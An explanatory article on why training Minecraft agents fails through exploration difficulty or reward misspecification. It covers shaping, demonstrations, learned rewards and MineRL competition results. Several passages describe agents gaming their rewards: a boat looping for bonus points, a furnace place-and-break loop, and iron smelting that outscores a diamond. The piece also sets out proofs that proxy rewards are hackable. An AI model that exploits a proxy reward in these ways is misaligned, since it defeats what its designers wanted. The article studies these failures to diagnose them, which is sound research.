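# Exploration difficulty and reward misspecification in Minecraft diamond and building tasks

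## Two Minecraft tasks and two ways training can fail

Researchers use two ordinary activities in the video game Minecraft, obtaining a diamond and building a house, to test whether a computer program can learn a long task. Both are hard to learn, for different reasons. A line of code can check whether a player has a diamond, but a program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets one. Houses are hard to score because, although people can judge whether a pile of blocks makes a good house, nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably agrees with them.

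Minecraft is set in a world of cubic blocks, and it generates fresh terrain for every new world. Players break blocks, collect what drops, combine the pieces into tools, and place blocks as walls and roofs. In *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) count 371 distinct items, many of which require other items first. The game has no score to maximise and no fixed story, as Fan, Wang and colleagues point out in *MINEDOJO*, a large collection of Minecraft tasks. Anyone training a program in it therefore has to supply the goal.

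Reinforcement learning is a way to train a program by scoring what it does. The program, or agent, acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation (in Minecraft, mainly the picture on the screen), chooses an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. One attempt, from a fresh start to success, death or the time limit, is an episode. Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ when the network has parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

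$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ over an episode of $T$ steps. In practice the training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so that actions which came before high totals become more likely. The designer's wishes enter this formula only through $r_t$.

Guss and colleagues turned getting a diamond into a standard task, ObtainDiamond, for a 2019 competition. The agent starts at a random spot in a random world with an empty inventory. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of the relevant items it carries. It can turn, walk, hit, place blocks, craft and smelt, and each craft or smelt is a single command. The episode ends when the agent dies, gets a diamond or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes at the game's 20 steps a second. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave their agent the keyboard and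 mouse that people use, which can make the same task far harder because crafting means opening a menu and dragging items into slots.

### From an empty inventory to a diamond

The route to a diamond runs through eleven other items.

1. Hit a tree until it drops a log.
2. Turn the log into planks, and some of the planks into sticks.
3. Build a crafting table from planks.
4. At the table, make a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks.
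5. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe. Three pieces go into a stone pickaxe and eight into a furnace.
6. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe.
7. Smelt the ore into iron ingots in the furnace, with wood or coal as fuel.
8. Make an iron pickaxe from three ingots and two sticks.
9. Dig down to diamond ore and mine it with the iron pickaxe.

A player cannot skip steps except by finding the needed items in a chest. Collecting stone requires a pickaxe, collecting iron ore requires at least a stone pickaxe, and collecting diamonds requires at least an iron one. The player must also search for the diamonds. Guss and colleagues describe diamonds as 2 to 10 times rarer than other ores, but elsewhere in the same proposal they describe iron as 20 times more common than diamonds. Diamonds lie deep underground, among lava and enemies, and in ObtainDiamond dying ends the episode.

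Baker and colleagues timed proficient players along the chain. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds (about 970 actions), wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. Their well-known figure of over 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, is for a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks. That figure is a lower bound on the median, because fewer than half of the attempts succeeded within 20 minutes. For a single diamond, Scheller and colleagues give less than 15 minutes for experienced players, which would be at most 18,000 actions at 20 a second. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the diamond task as a sequence of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. About 20,000 actions is a reasonable working estimate for the diamond task.

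### A house that fits the village

The house task comes from a later competition in which human judges replace a score. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) defines the task, BuildVillageHouse, in a few lines of English, with no reward function. The agent starts in a village and must build a new house in the style of the existing ones without damaging the village. The organisers supply the building materials, so the agent can skip the long chain of tools. In a companion task, FindCave, which also has no reward function, the agent starts on a plain and must find a naturally generated cave.

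In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) collected recordings of experienced players, who took an average of 60 seconds to find a cave and 391 seconds, about six and a half minutes, to build a village house. Building a house therefore takes a person less time than getting a diamond.

Fan and colleagues draw the line between the two sorts of task formally. A "programmatic" task in their collection comes with a success check, a function

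$$f_S : s_t \rightarrow \{0, 1\}$$

that takes the current state of the simulated world and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. "Obtain 1 diamond" is such a task. A "creative" task, such as building a modern house with two floors and a swimming pool, has a description and starting conditions but no $f_S$, because its success criterion is not well defined or not easy to automate. The two reasons are worth keeping apart, since a criterion that is merely laborious to automate may yield to more programming.

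### Exploration difficulty and reward misspecification

Suppose the reward is 1 for a diamond and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse, meaning it is zero except on a rare event. It is also correct, because a policy can earn more of it only by getting diamonds more often. If an untrained policy gets a diamond in a fraction $p$ of its episodes, it needs $1/p$ episodes on average to reach its first success, and every episode before that has a total reward of zero. An episode in which the agent made an iron pickaxe scores the same as one in which it walked into a lake, so the training algorithm has no basis for preferring either. This is exploration difficulty, where the reward is correct but the agent reaches rewarded behaviour too rarely to learn from it.

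The fraction $p$ is tiny because it is a product of twelve probabilities. If $q_i$ is the chance of getting the $i$-th item once the agent has the earlier ones, then $p = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_{12}$. If every $q_i$ were as high as one in ten, $p$ would be one in a trillion.

For an agent with a keyboard and a mouse, one in ten is far too high a chance even for the log. Baker and colleagues note that an agent already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get a log, and that a policy which presses it at random, half the time, manages this with probability $(1/2)^{60}$. At 20 steps a second, with a tree always in front of it, such an agent would wait more than three billion years on average for its first log. An actual untrained network wouldn't press the button exactly half the time, so the figure is only a rough illustration, but it explains why Guss and colleagues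 call a diamond "practically impossible" by naive random exploration. Other methods can succeed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports an algorithm that learned to collect diamonds from scratch, without human data. Hafner and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the task to sparse rewards, exploration, long time horizons and the variety of the generated worlds, and they had no trouble specifying what counts as a diamond.

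Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward itself. It is present when the reward ranks behaviours differently from the way the designer ranks them, so that for some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

although the designer would rather have $\pi'$. Training on such a reward can lead away from the goal, and a better training algorithm can lead away from it faster. Shah and colleagues cite a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent rewarded with the game's points found that it could circle forever collecting bonus items and never finish the race. They trace the problem to the role a reward function plays in training. The algorithm treats it as the complete definition of good behaviour in every situation that can arise, when it is really one piece of evidence, possibly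 flawed, about what the designer wants.

The reward for building a house is easy to misspecify. Milani and colleagues count right mouse clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks a player has placed. They suggest tracking this number during training as a sign of progress, but warn against rewarding it because an agent could easily exploit it. An agent rewarded for each block it places could stack dirt in a field until time ran out and outscore a careful builder.

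Exploration difficulty and reward misspecification can each occur without the other. An agent that tried every possible arrangement of blocks would have no exploration difficulty, but it would still need a score for each arrangement before it could prefer the good houses. Conversely, if a perfect judge gave an untrained agent 1 for an acceptable house and 0 otherwise, the reward would be correct, but the agent would keep receiving 0 because it wouldn't build an acceptable house. Minecraft has examples of all four combinations: both problems, neither, or only one of the two.

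| | An untrained agent gets there often enough to learn | An untrained agent almost never gets there |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can check it** | Chopping a log, from a start in a forest with an iron axe | Obtaining a diamond |
| **No program reliably agrees with people about it** | Finding a cave | Building a house that fits the village |

The log is in the left-hand column only because of the task's starting conditions. In a practice task by Guss and colleagues, the agent starts among trees with an iron axe, and a random policy averaged 3.8 logs per episode over its best run of 100 episodes. Without the axe, and with keyboard and mouse controls, the log belongs in the right-hand column.

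Where to place the cave task is also a matter of judgement. It can be argued to belong under "often enough" because it consists mainly of walking and takes people only a minute. But human time is a weak guide to what an untrained agent can do, since the log takes a person three seconds and the coin-tosser billions of years. The cave task also lies close to the line between the rows, because a program with access to the map of blocks could test for a natural hollow with rock overhead and would go wrong mostly on doubtful cases such as a shallow overhang or an open ravine.

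The house task combines exploration difficulty with reward misspecification, so the usual contrast between the diamond and house tasks is less clear-cut than it sounds. An agent that fails to build a good house may have failed because it lacked a usable reward, because it had never put four walls together, or both.

### Who or what does the checking

People can check a house without difficulty. In Shah and colleagues' competition, a judge watches videos of two agents and decides which did the task better. Milani and colleagues also asked judges further questions, such as how well the new house matches the village's style. Shah and colleagues expect judgements to vary considerably and plan to average this out over many comparisons. They also acknowledge that judges may give weight to features that matter little. When discussing recommender systems, they concede that people may reasonably disagree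 about users' well-being, and taste in houses surely varies at least as much.

Programs can also check parts of a house. Comparing the map of blocks before and after the episode shows whether the agent damaged the village, and a few more lines of code could check for a door, a closed roof and the local kind of wood. A windowless box with a door would pass all of these checks. No program matches people's judgments across everything an agent might build, including odd structures that no human player would think of but that training might well find.

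A program can check for success using either the game's internal state or the screen image. For a diamond, a check on the state only has to read the inventory. It verifies only possession, so a diamond taken from a village chest would pass, which matters only if the designer wanted the agent to mine it. A check on the screen image has to recognise the diamond as a small icon, which may be in a part of the inventory the player has not opened. Baker and colleagues chose images of 128 by 128 pixels because menu details were not discernible in smaller ones. Their software reads the inventory to keep records, but the agent receives only the image. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap train a network on recorded video with reward labels to predict the reward, which turns a check on the state into an approximate check on the image.

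Shah and colleagues forbid contestants in their competition from using the game's internal state, even during training. In their example, a contestant may not extract a signal for whether the agent is inside a village and use it to build a reward, because applications outside the game usually provide no such signal.

Human judgement is the check that works for all four tasks in the table, but it is slow. Milani and colleagues report 273 hours of labour for 3,049 comparisons, a little over five minutes each. Baker and colleagues trained their diamond-seeking agent for about 1.3 million episodes. At five minutes an episode, human judges would have needed more than 100,000 hours to score them. People can therefore grade a finished agent, but they cannot supply the reward for every episode of a training run that long.

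Researchers have three main remedies for an agent that does not learn. They can add rewards for intermediate progress, as the diamond competition did by rewarding each item on the way. They can supply demonstrations, which are recordings of people playing, for the agent to imitate. Or they can replace a hand-written reward rule with a learned reward, which comes from a model trained on labels, on video and text, or on human comparisons. It is not obvious from these descriptions whether each remedy addresses hard exploration or a misspecified reward, or where fixing one problem causes the other. A reward for iron ore gives the agent something to learn from early, but it may also rank behaviours wrongly. A recording of someone building a house contains the key presses that lead to a house and some information about what people consider a good one. A learned reward for houses might agree with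 people's judgments and still give only low scores to an agent that cannot yet build a wall.

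## What can be shown on paper about shaping, demonstrations and learned rewards

Arithmetic and a few short proofs are enough to establish much about shaping, demonstrations and learned rewards before anyone trains an agent. The analysis starts at the point where learning stalls.

### Why an agent learns nothing before its first success

Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps a table of estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward to come after action $a$ in state $s$. After every step the algorithm corrects one entry, by a rule that Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

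$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and only a diamond gives a reward. Until the first diamond, $r$ and every entry in the table are zero, so each correction leaves the table unchanged, no matter how many episodes the agent runs. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly have the same problem, because they scale each adjustment by the reward that followed the action.

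The first diamond changes only one entry in the value table, the one for the action that mined it. Later episodes have to pass through the same state before the value spreads to earlier actions, so the agent needs more episodes even after its first success.

The chance of a diamond is a product of twelve chances, so at one in ten each, a reward for the diamond alone means an average wait of a trillion episodes. Now suppose the agent earns a milestone reward for each item. It gets the first item, and a reward for it, after about 10 episodes. If it masters that step before going on, the second item takes another 10 episodes, and so on down the chain. With $q_i$ as the chance of the $i$-th item, as before, the average wait becomes

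$$\frac{1}{q_1} + \frac{1}{q_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{q_{12}} = 120.$$

The figure of 120 is optimistic because it assumes that an agent masters a step after succeeding once. If each step took a thousand successes to learn, the total would be 120,000 episodes. If the agent learned from one success but could repeat each earlier step only half the time, it would need about 41,000. Even under these more pessimistic assumptions, the total is far below a trillion, because the episodes needed for each step are added rather than multiplied.

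The sum is still enormous if one of its terms is, and with a keyboard and mouse, the term for the first item, the log, is enormous. The coin-tossing policy of Baker and colleagues makes the 60 consecutive attacks needed for a log only about once in $10^{18}$ tries. The game notes in *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which has a language model write Minecraft rewards, also give 60 successive steps as the usual time to break a block. No milestone comes before the log, so an agent rewarded for logs is as stuck as one rewarded for diamonds.

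Changing the controls can remove this obstacle without changing the reward. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), each choice to move or attack lasts for four game steps. Sixty steps of attacking therefore take 15 choices, and an agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each choice would make all 15 correctly once in 32,768 tries on average. The agent also has a "channel attack" action that repeats the attack for a fixed number of choices, fewer with a better tool, so choosing it once can cover most of the sixty steps.

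### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Milestone rewards help by changing the reward, so they may also change which policy scores best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without this side effect. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, which assigns every state a number for how promising it is. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

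$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Reaching a more promising state pays, and slipping back costs. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot affect which policy is best, but $\Phi(s_N)$ can because the agent influences where it finishes.

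In an example from Grześ, the agent can end the episode from one state at $g_1$, which gives no reward, or at $g_2$, which gives a reward of 100. The designer has mistakenly given $g_1$ a potential of 1,000 and $g_2$ a potential of 10, while the state before them has a potential of zero. With shaping, the return is $1000\gamma$ for $g_1$ and $100 + 10\gamma$ for $g_2$, so the agent does better by choosing $g_1$ whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends prevents this. That includes states where the episode reaches its time limit, which matters in a task with a limit of 18,000 steps.

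Rewards that cancel out can still help because the potential $\Phi$ works as a first guess about which states are worth visiting. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a Q-learning agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose table starts from the values of $\Phi$ instead of from zero. An agent that starts with a high estimate for holding an iron pickaxe will keep returning to that state and trying things from there until it finds a diamond, which supports the estimate, or until repeated failures lower it.

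The extra rewards from potential-based shaping add the same constant to every episode that starts from the same potential, so an algorithm that compares only the totals of whole episodes gains nothing from them. For example, an episode that ends with an iron pickaxe still scores the same as one that ends in a lake. Only algorithms that learn from estimates partway through an episode, such as Q-learning, can benefit. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a poor potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the best policy stays the same.

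Perhaps for these reasons, designers often use shaping that lacks the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used simpler shaping that can change the best policy. According to the Brown slides, for any such shaping reward there is some environment where an agent can exploit it. Whether Minecraft is such an environment depends on the particular shaping rewards.

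### The payments in the diamond competition

The *General Information* page for MineRL, the software package used in the diamond competition, lists the reward an agent receives in ObtainDiamond the first time it obtains each item.

| Item | Payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 35 |
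| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the reward schedule as doubling at each stage and quadrupling for the diamond. That is nearly right, but the reward stays the same from the stick to the crafting table and from the furnace to the stone pickaxe.

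Partway through an episode, the schedule looks like potential-based shaping. Let $\Phi$ be the running total for the items obtained so far and set $\gamma$ to 1. The reward for each new item before the diamond is then exactly $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Unlike potential-based shaping, the schedule does not subtract this total at the end of the episode. An agent that finishes with an iron pickaxe and no diamond keeps its 547 points. These points are the leftover term $\Phi(s_N)$, which should be zero in potential-based shaping.

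The leftover can reverse a ranking. Imagine a careful policy that makes an iron pickaxe in every episode and never finds a diamond. It averages 547. A bolder policy finds a diamond in a quarter of its episodes and in the rest dies with everything up to the stone pickaxe. It averages

$$0.25 \times 1571 + 0.75 \times 99 = 467.$$

The bolder policy is better for getting diamonds, but the schedule ranks it lower. The schedule is therefore misspecified as a reward for diamonds, even though everything it rewards is something a player needs. If the schedule subtracted the agent's milestone points at the end of the episode, the careful policy would average 0 and the bolder one 256.

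A policy can average more than 547 only by finding diamonds, and an agent that already holds an iron pickaxe loses no reward by looking for one. The bad incentive applies earlier, when the agent can choose between safely making a pickaxe and a riskier attempt at the whole chain. Even then, a policy that mines a diamond by the full route in more than 547/1,571 of its episodes, about 35 percent, outscores every policy that never finds one. Dividing the rewards for the earlier milestones by 100 would lower that threshold to about half a percent, but would also weaken the early signal.

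It matters that the schedule rewards each item only the first time the agent obtains it. MineRL also offers a dense version of the task, which pays every time the agent obtains an item on the list. In that version, one piece of iron earns 64 as ore and 128 as an ingot, so six pieces earn 1,152, which is more than a diamond earns. An agent could therefore score very well by repeatedly mining and smelting iron, without finding a diamond.

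Even the once-only version may not always have worked as documented. In a forum thread, *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, a user of MineRL 0.2.4 reported repeatedly earning 32 points in ObtainDiamond by placing a furnace, breaking it and picking it up. Doing this 32 times would earn as many points as a diamond. An organiser replied that this should not happen. A later message announced a fix in version 0.2.5, but the thread also discussed a fault with equipping tools, and it is unclear which problem was fixed.

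Grześ recalls that early experiments with shaping produced similar loops, in which agents kept revisiting a rewarded area because leaving it carried no penalty. A potential based on what the agent currently holds would subtract 32 points when the agent put the furnace down, so the loop would yield no net reward. The dense version of MineRL's navigation task works this way. It rewards the agent at each step for getting closer to the target and penalizes it for moving away, so walking in circles yields no net reward.

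Rewarding each item only once also means the agent needs memory. An agent that has turned its only log into planks has no log in its inventory, and it can't tell from the inventory whether the next log will be rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) studies rewards that depend on history in this way. A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the game and tracks what has happened. In the paper's mining example, the agent must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then reach a market. It receives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum, and nothing if it skips the equipment. For the diamond schedule, a list of twelve yes-or-no entries would be enough memory. Adding that list to the state makes the running total of rewards a proper potential, and the schedule then differs from safe shaping only because it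 lacks the deduction at the end.

### Demonstrations as a guide and as evidence

Demonstrations can show an agent where to go while a separate rule defines success, or they can serve as evidence of what counts as success.

Behavioural cloning does the guiding job. It adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_t -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t),$$

so that the policy gives high probability to the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took after seeing observations $o_1$ to $o_t$. The formula contains no reward. Baker and colleagues point out that this kind of training doesn't need the agent to act in the game at all, so it cannot suffer from an exploration bottleneck.

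A small change in a policy's action probabilities can greatly change how often it succeeds. A policy that holds the attack button with probability 0.9 at each step gets its log about once in 560 tries, while one that holds it with probability 0.99 succeeds more than half the time. Across the whole chain, if imitation raises the chance of getting each of the twelve items from one in ten to one in two, the average wait for a diamond falls from a trillion episodes to 4,096. Reinforcement learning can then start from the imitating policy, with a reward for diamonds alone. Demonstrations used this way address exploration difficulty without introducing errors into a correct reward.

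Recorded demonstrations can also be used to infer a reward, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Milani and colleagues report that teams in the 2019 competition used demonstrations in both ways. Scheller's team first trained its networks to predict the recorded actions and then improved them with the competition's reward. TD240 drew on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a discriminator network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrators'. The team used this discriminator as its reward function.

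Players can build a nice house without being able to define one, so a designer might learn the reward for the house task from recordings of their play. But behaviour leaves the reward underdetermined. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding potential-based shaping also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so recordings of that behaviour can't distinguish between these rewards.

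More worrying alternatives are easy to invent. Suppose every recording shows a player building an oak house in an oak village. The player may have wanted to match the village, but the recordings fit equally well with a preference for oak, or with a rule that a house needs four walls, a door and at least sixty planks. An oak house in an oak village can satisfy all three, but they call for different houses in a desert village.

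*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how ambiguous the reward remains even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator behaves optimally, the recordings show the best actions in the states the demonstrator visits. In states the demonstrator could have reached but didn't, the reward can take almost any value, as long as it gives the demonstrator no reason to go there. A skilled builder never leaves half a roof on a house or buries a villager's front door, so the recordings contain little information about how bad those outcomes are.

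This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that, for most of the data sources they study, any reward consistent with the data leads to behaviour that is optimal under the true reward, provided the agent acts in the same environment and finds an optimal policy. Both conditions are hard to meet. Real training seldom finds the best policy, and they note that it may then matter whether the learned reward ranks all policies correctly, not just the best ones. The environment may also change, and if actions have different effects in use than in training, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever those effects differ. This last result applies to rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. The proofs also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, which Minecraft is not, so the result is best read as a warning about relying on recordings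 alone.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about what that reward is, if the demonstrators' behaviour includes a specific kind of randomness. In the house example, recordings from desert and snowy villages would rule out a preference for oak, but they would still provide little information about mistakes that good players don't make.

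### What a learned reward can add

People can judge houses that they would never build, including bad ones, and this gives a learned reward information that demonstrations lack. A common method shows a person two episodes and asks which is better. The standard model of the answers, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse, gives the probability that the person prefers episode 2 as

$$P(2 \succ 1) = \frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}},$$

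where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two episodes and $\beta$ measures how consistent the person is. A network can learn a reward by adjusting its own $G$ values until the formula fits the recorded answers. If two houses differ by $1/\beta$, the judge prefers the better one about 73 percent of the time. At twice that difference, the figure is 88 percent.

Occasional mistakes make the answers more informative, because under this model the rate of disagreement shows how much better one house is than another, while a perfectly consistent judge would reveal only their order. With unlimited comparisons of every possible episode, the answers would determine the reward except for changes that don't affect the ranking of policies. A real project has only a few thousand comparisons of whichever episodes were recorded, and its judges may not follow the formula.

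The resulting model can score a million episodes without taking more of people's time. It therefore makes up for the lack of a rule for scoring houses, but it doesn't help an untrained agent build a house. It is also still a proxy for the judgement the designer cares about.

How much the difference matters depends on the model's errors. Suppose its score for a house is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A house that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average. Picking the highest-scoring houses still improves quality, but the expected gain is half the gain in score. This calculation no longer applies if the model makes much larger errors on structures unlike any in its training data. A training algorithm searches for high scores wherever they occur, so it can end up producing those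 structures. Experiments are needed to find out whether learned judges for Minecraft make such errors.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that reward hacking is hard to rule out in principle. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. When policies may choose at random among actions in any proportion, no proxy is unhackable except in the trivial cases where one of the rewards is constant or the two are equivalent. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If the totals for two rewards increase in different directions as these frequencies change, some change raises one total and lowers the other.

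The theorem proves that a bad step exists, but not that training will take it. If the agent can choose only among a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too strict to be of much use because it rules out nearly every reward that anyone could write. A designer needs to know whether training on a particular proxy has made things worse.

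### Measuring reward and success separately

*Correlated Proxies* argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward, below which a result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the test that came out of this work. Take a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for example one that imitates people, and a proxy $\tilde r$ that correlates with the true reward $r$ under that policy. The proxy is hackable if

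$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total of the true reward and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that does best on the proxy. In words, optimising the proxy leaves the designer worse off than the reference policy did.

Nobody can compute the best policy for a Minecraft reward, but a designer can apply the same idea to the policy that training produced. This requires measuring the average training reward and the true success rate separately over the same episodes.

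If the agent's reward and its success at the task both stay low, the agent hasn't learned to earn the reward, so the reward has had little chance to mislead it. Exploration difficulty is a likely cause in a long task, but this diagnosis is provisional because a network that is too small, a badly chosen learning rate or a bug can produce the same result. A further check is to start some episodes partway through the task, for example with an iron pickaxe. If the agent learns from there, its difficulty was in reaching that point.

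High reward with low success points to misspecification, most clearly when reward rises during training while success falls. But whether a reward is high depends on what it is compared with. An agent that averages 547 on the competition's schedule without ever finding a diamond scores high compared with a beginner, but a diamond would earn it another 1,024, so it may never have come across one. Scoring a successful human recording with the same reward helps to distinguish misspecification from poor exploration. A recording in which a player makes every item and mines a diamond earns 1,571, so the schedule ranks that success above the agent's behaviour, and the agent's immediate problem is exploration. In the dense version of the task, an agent that smelted iron for the whole episode might well outscore the same recording. The reward would then be at fault, and better exploration would only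 help the agent smelt more iron.

An agent can also succeed at the task and earn a lower reward. If it took a diamond from a chest at the start of an episode, it would earn 1,024 and miss the other 547. Under the schedule, it would score lower than an agent that made everything on the list first, although both have the diamond.

The procedure relies on a trustworthy measure of success. For diamonds, the inventory provides one, although measuring rare successes takes many episodes. An agent that finds diamonds in 3 percent of its episodes will find none in a sample of 100 about one time in twenty. For houses, people have to judge a sample of the results. A learned judge cannot check a policy that trained on its scores, because the reward and the supposed success rate would then be the same number. In Milani and colleagues' study of human judges, each comparison took roughly five minutes. At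 that rate, a hundred comparisons take a little over eight hours.

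## Diamond competitions with a written reward

The MineRL competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2021 tested the diamond task with an undisputed goal and a milestone reward for each item on the way. No team got a diamond under the main rules in any of the three years. In 2023, Hafner and colleagues reported an agent that learned to collect diamonds without human data, but the competition results are still useful because many teams worked on the same task with the same reward (47 in 2019, 95 in 2020 and 59 in 2021).

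### The budget and the rules

In the ObtainDiamond task, the agent received a small image and item counts, and episodes lasted 15 minutes. Training could use at most 8 million game steps, including any the agent skipped, which is about 111 hours of play or 444 full-length episodes. For comparison, Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, note that well-known algorithms needed between 44 million and over 200 million frames to reach human level on Atari games.

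The organisers also limited computing power. In the final round, teams submitted only their training code, which the organisers ran from scratch for six days in 2019 and for four days on a single graphics card in later years.

To make up for the small budget, the organisers supplied over 60 million frames of recorded human play. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SEIHAI*, count just 211 recordings of the diamond task itself. Most of the rest cover only parts of it, such as chopping trees.

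The organisers wanted methods that would work outside Minecraft, so they banned built-in knowledge of the game. Teams could not reward an agent for approaching tree-like objects or program it to change policies when a certain item appeared in the inventory, but they could use a "curiosity" bonus for reaching any new situation. In 2019 teams could still shorten the list of actions by hand, and Milani and colleagues report that all the top nine did. From 2020 the organisers prevented this by encoding the actions and the inventory as lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning.

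A team's score was its trained agent's average total reward over 100 or 200 episodes, under the milestone schedule, which adds up to 1,571.

### Three years of scores

| Competition | Best score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | 39.55 | None |
| 2021, main track | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, introductory track | 645.55 | 21 in 100 episodes |

Milani and colleagues write that the best team of 2019 obtained the "penultimate prerequisite item", which could mean the iron pickaxe or the ingot before it. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, list a 2020 winner with 72.51 points. According to Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, the organisers later disqualified the original winner for breaking the rules, which left an agent called SEIHAI in first place with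 39.55. The encoded actions made the task harder, so the drop from 2019 doesn't mean that methods got worse.

Scheller and colleagues calculated that the recorded human games averaged 1,004 points. The reward therefore ranked ordinary human play far above every agent in the main track, and the agents' problem was earning the reward at all. The schedule favoured cautious players who made iron pickaxes, but this bias hardly mattered here because the agents almost never made one.

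An average score can misrepresent a typical episode. In Mao and colleagues' breakdown of SEIHAI's 200 test episodes, the agent collected no logs in 72, often because it had started in water, in a desert or on a cliff. It made a wooden pickaxe in 46 percent of episodes, dug cobblestone in 36 percent and reached iron ore in 7 percent, but never smelted an ingot. About 88 percent of its points came from the 61 episodes in which it had at least a furnace and a stone pickaxe.

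Agents achieved little with milestone rewards unless they also learned from human recordings. Rainbow, one of the organisers' sample programs in 2020, used the recordings only to build its list of actions and then learned from the reward alone. It scored 0.42, less than one log per episode. In 2019, the team karolisram used reinforcement learning without any human data and came ninth with 7.87. The team mc_rl trained only on recordings and came second with 42.41.

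The same gap appears at the first step of the chain, chopping trees. In the practice task for this step, Guss and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm collected 3.7 logs per episode, no better than random play, while behavioural cloning collected 43.9.

### How the leading agents worked

Most of the leading teams divided the task into stages and trained a separate policy for each, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. SEIHAI had five policies, one each for chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe, digging stone, making stone tools and searching for everything after that. Another network, trained on the recordings, selected which policy to use at each moment.

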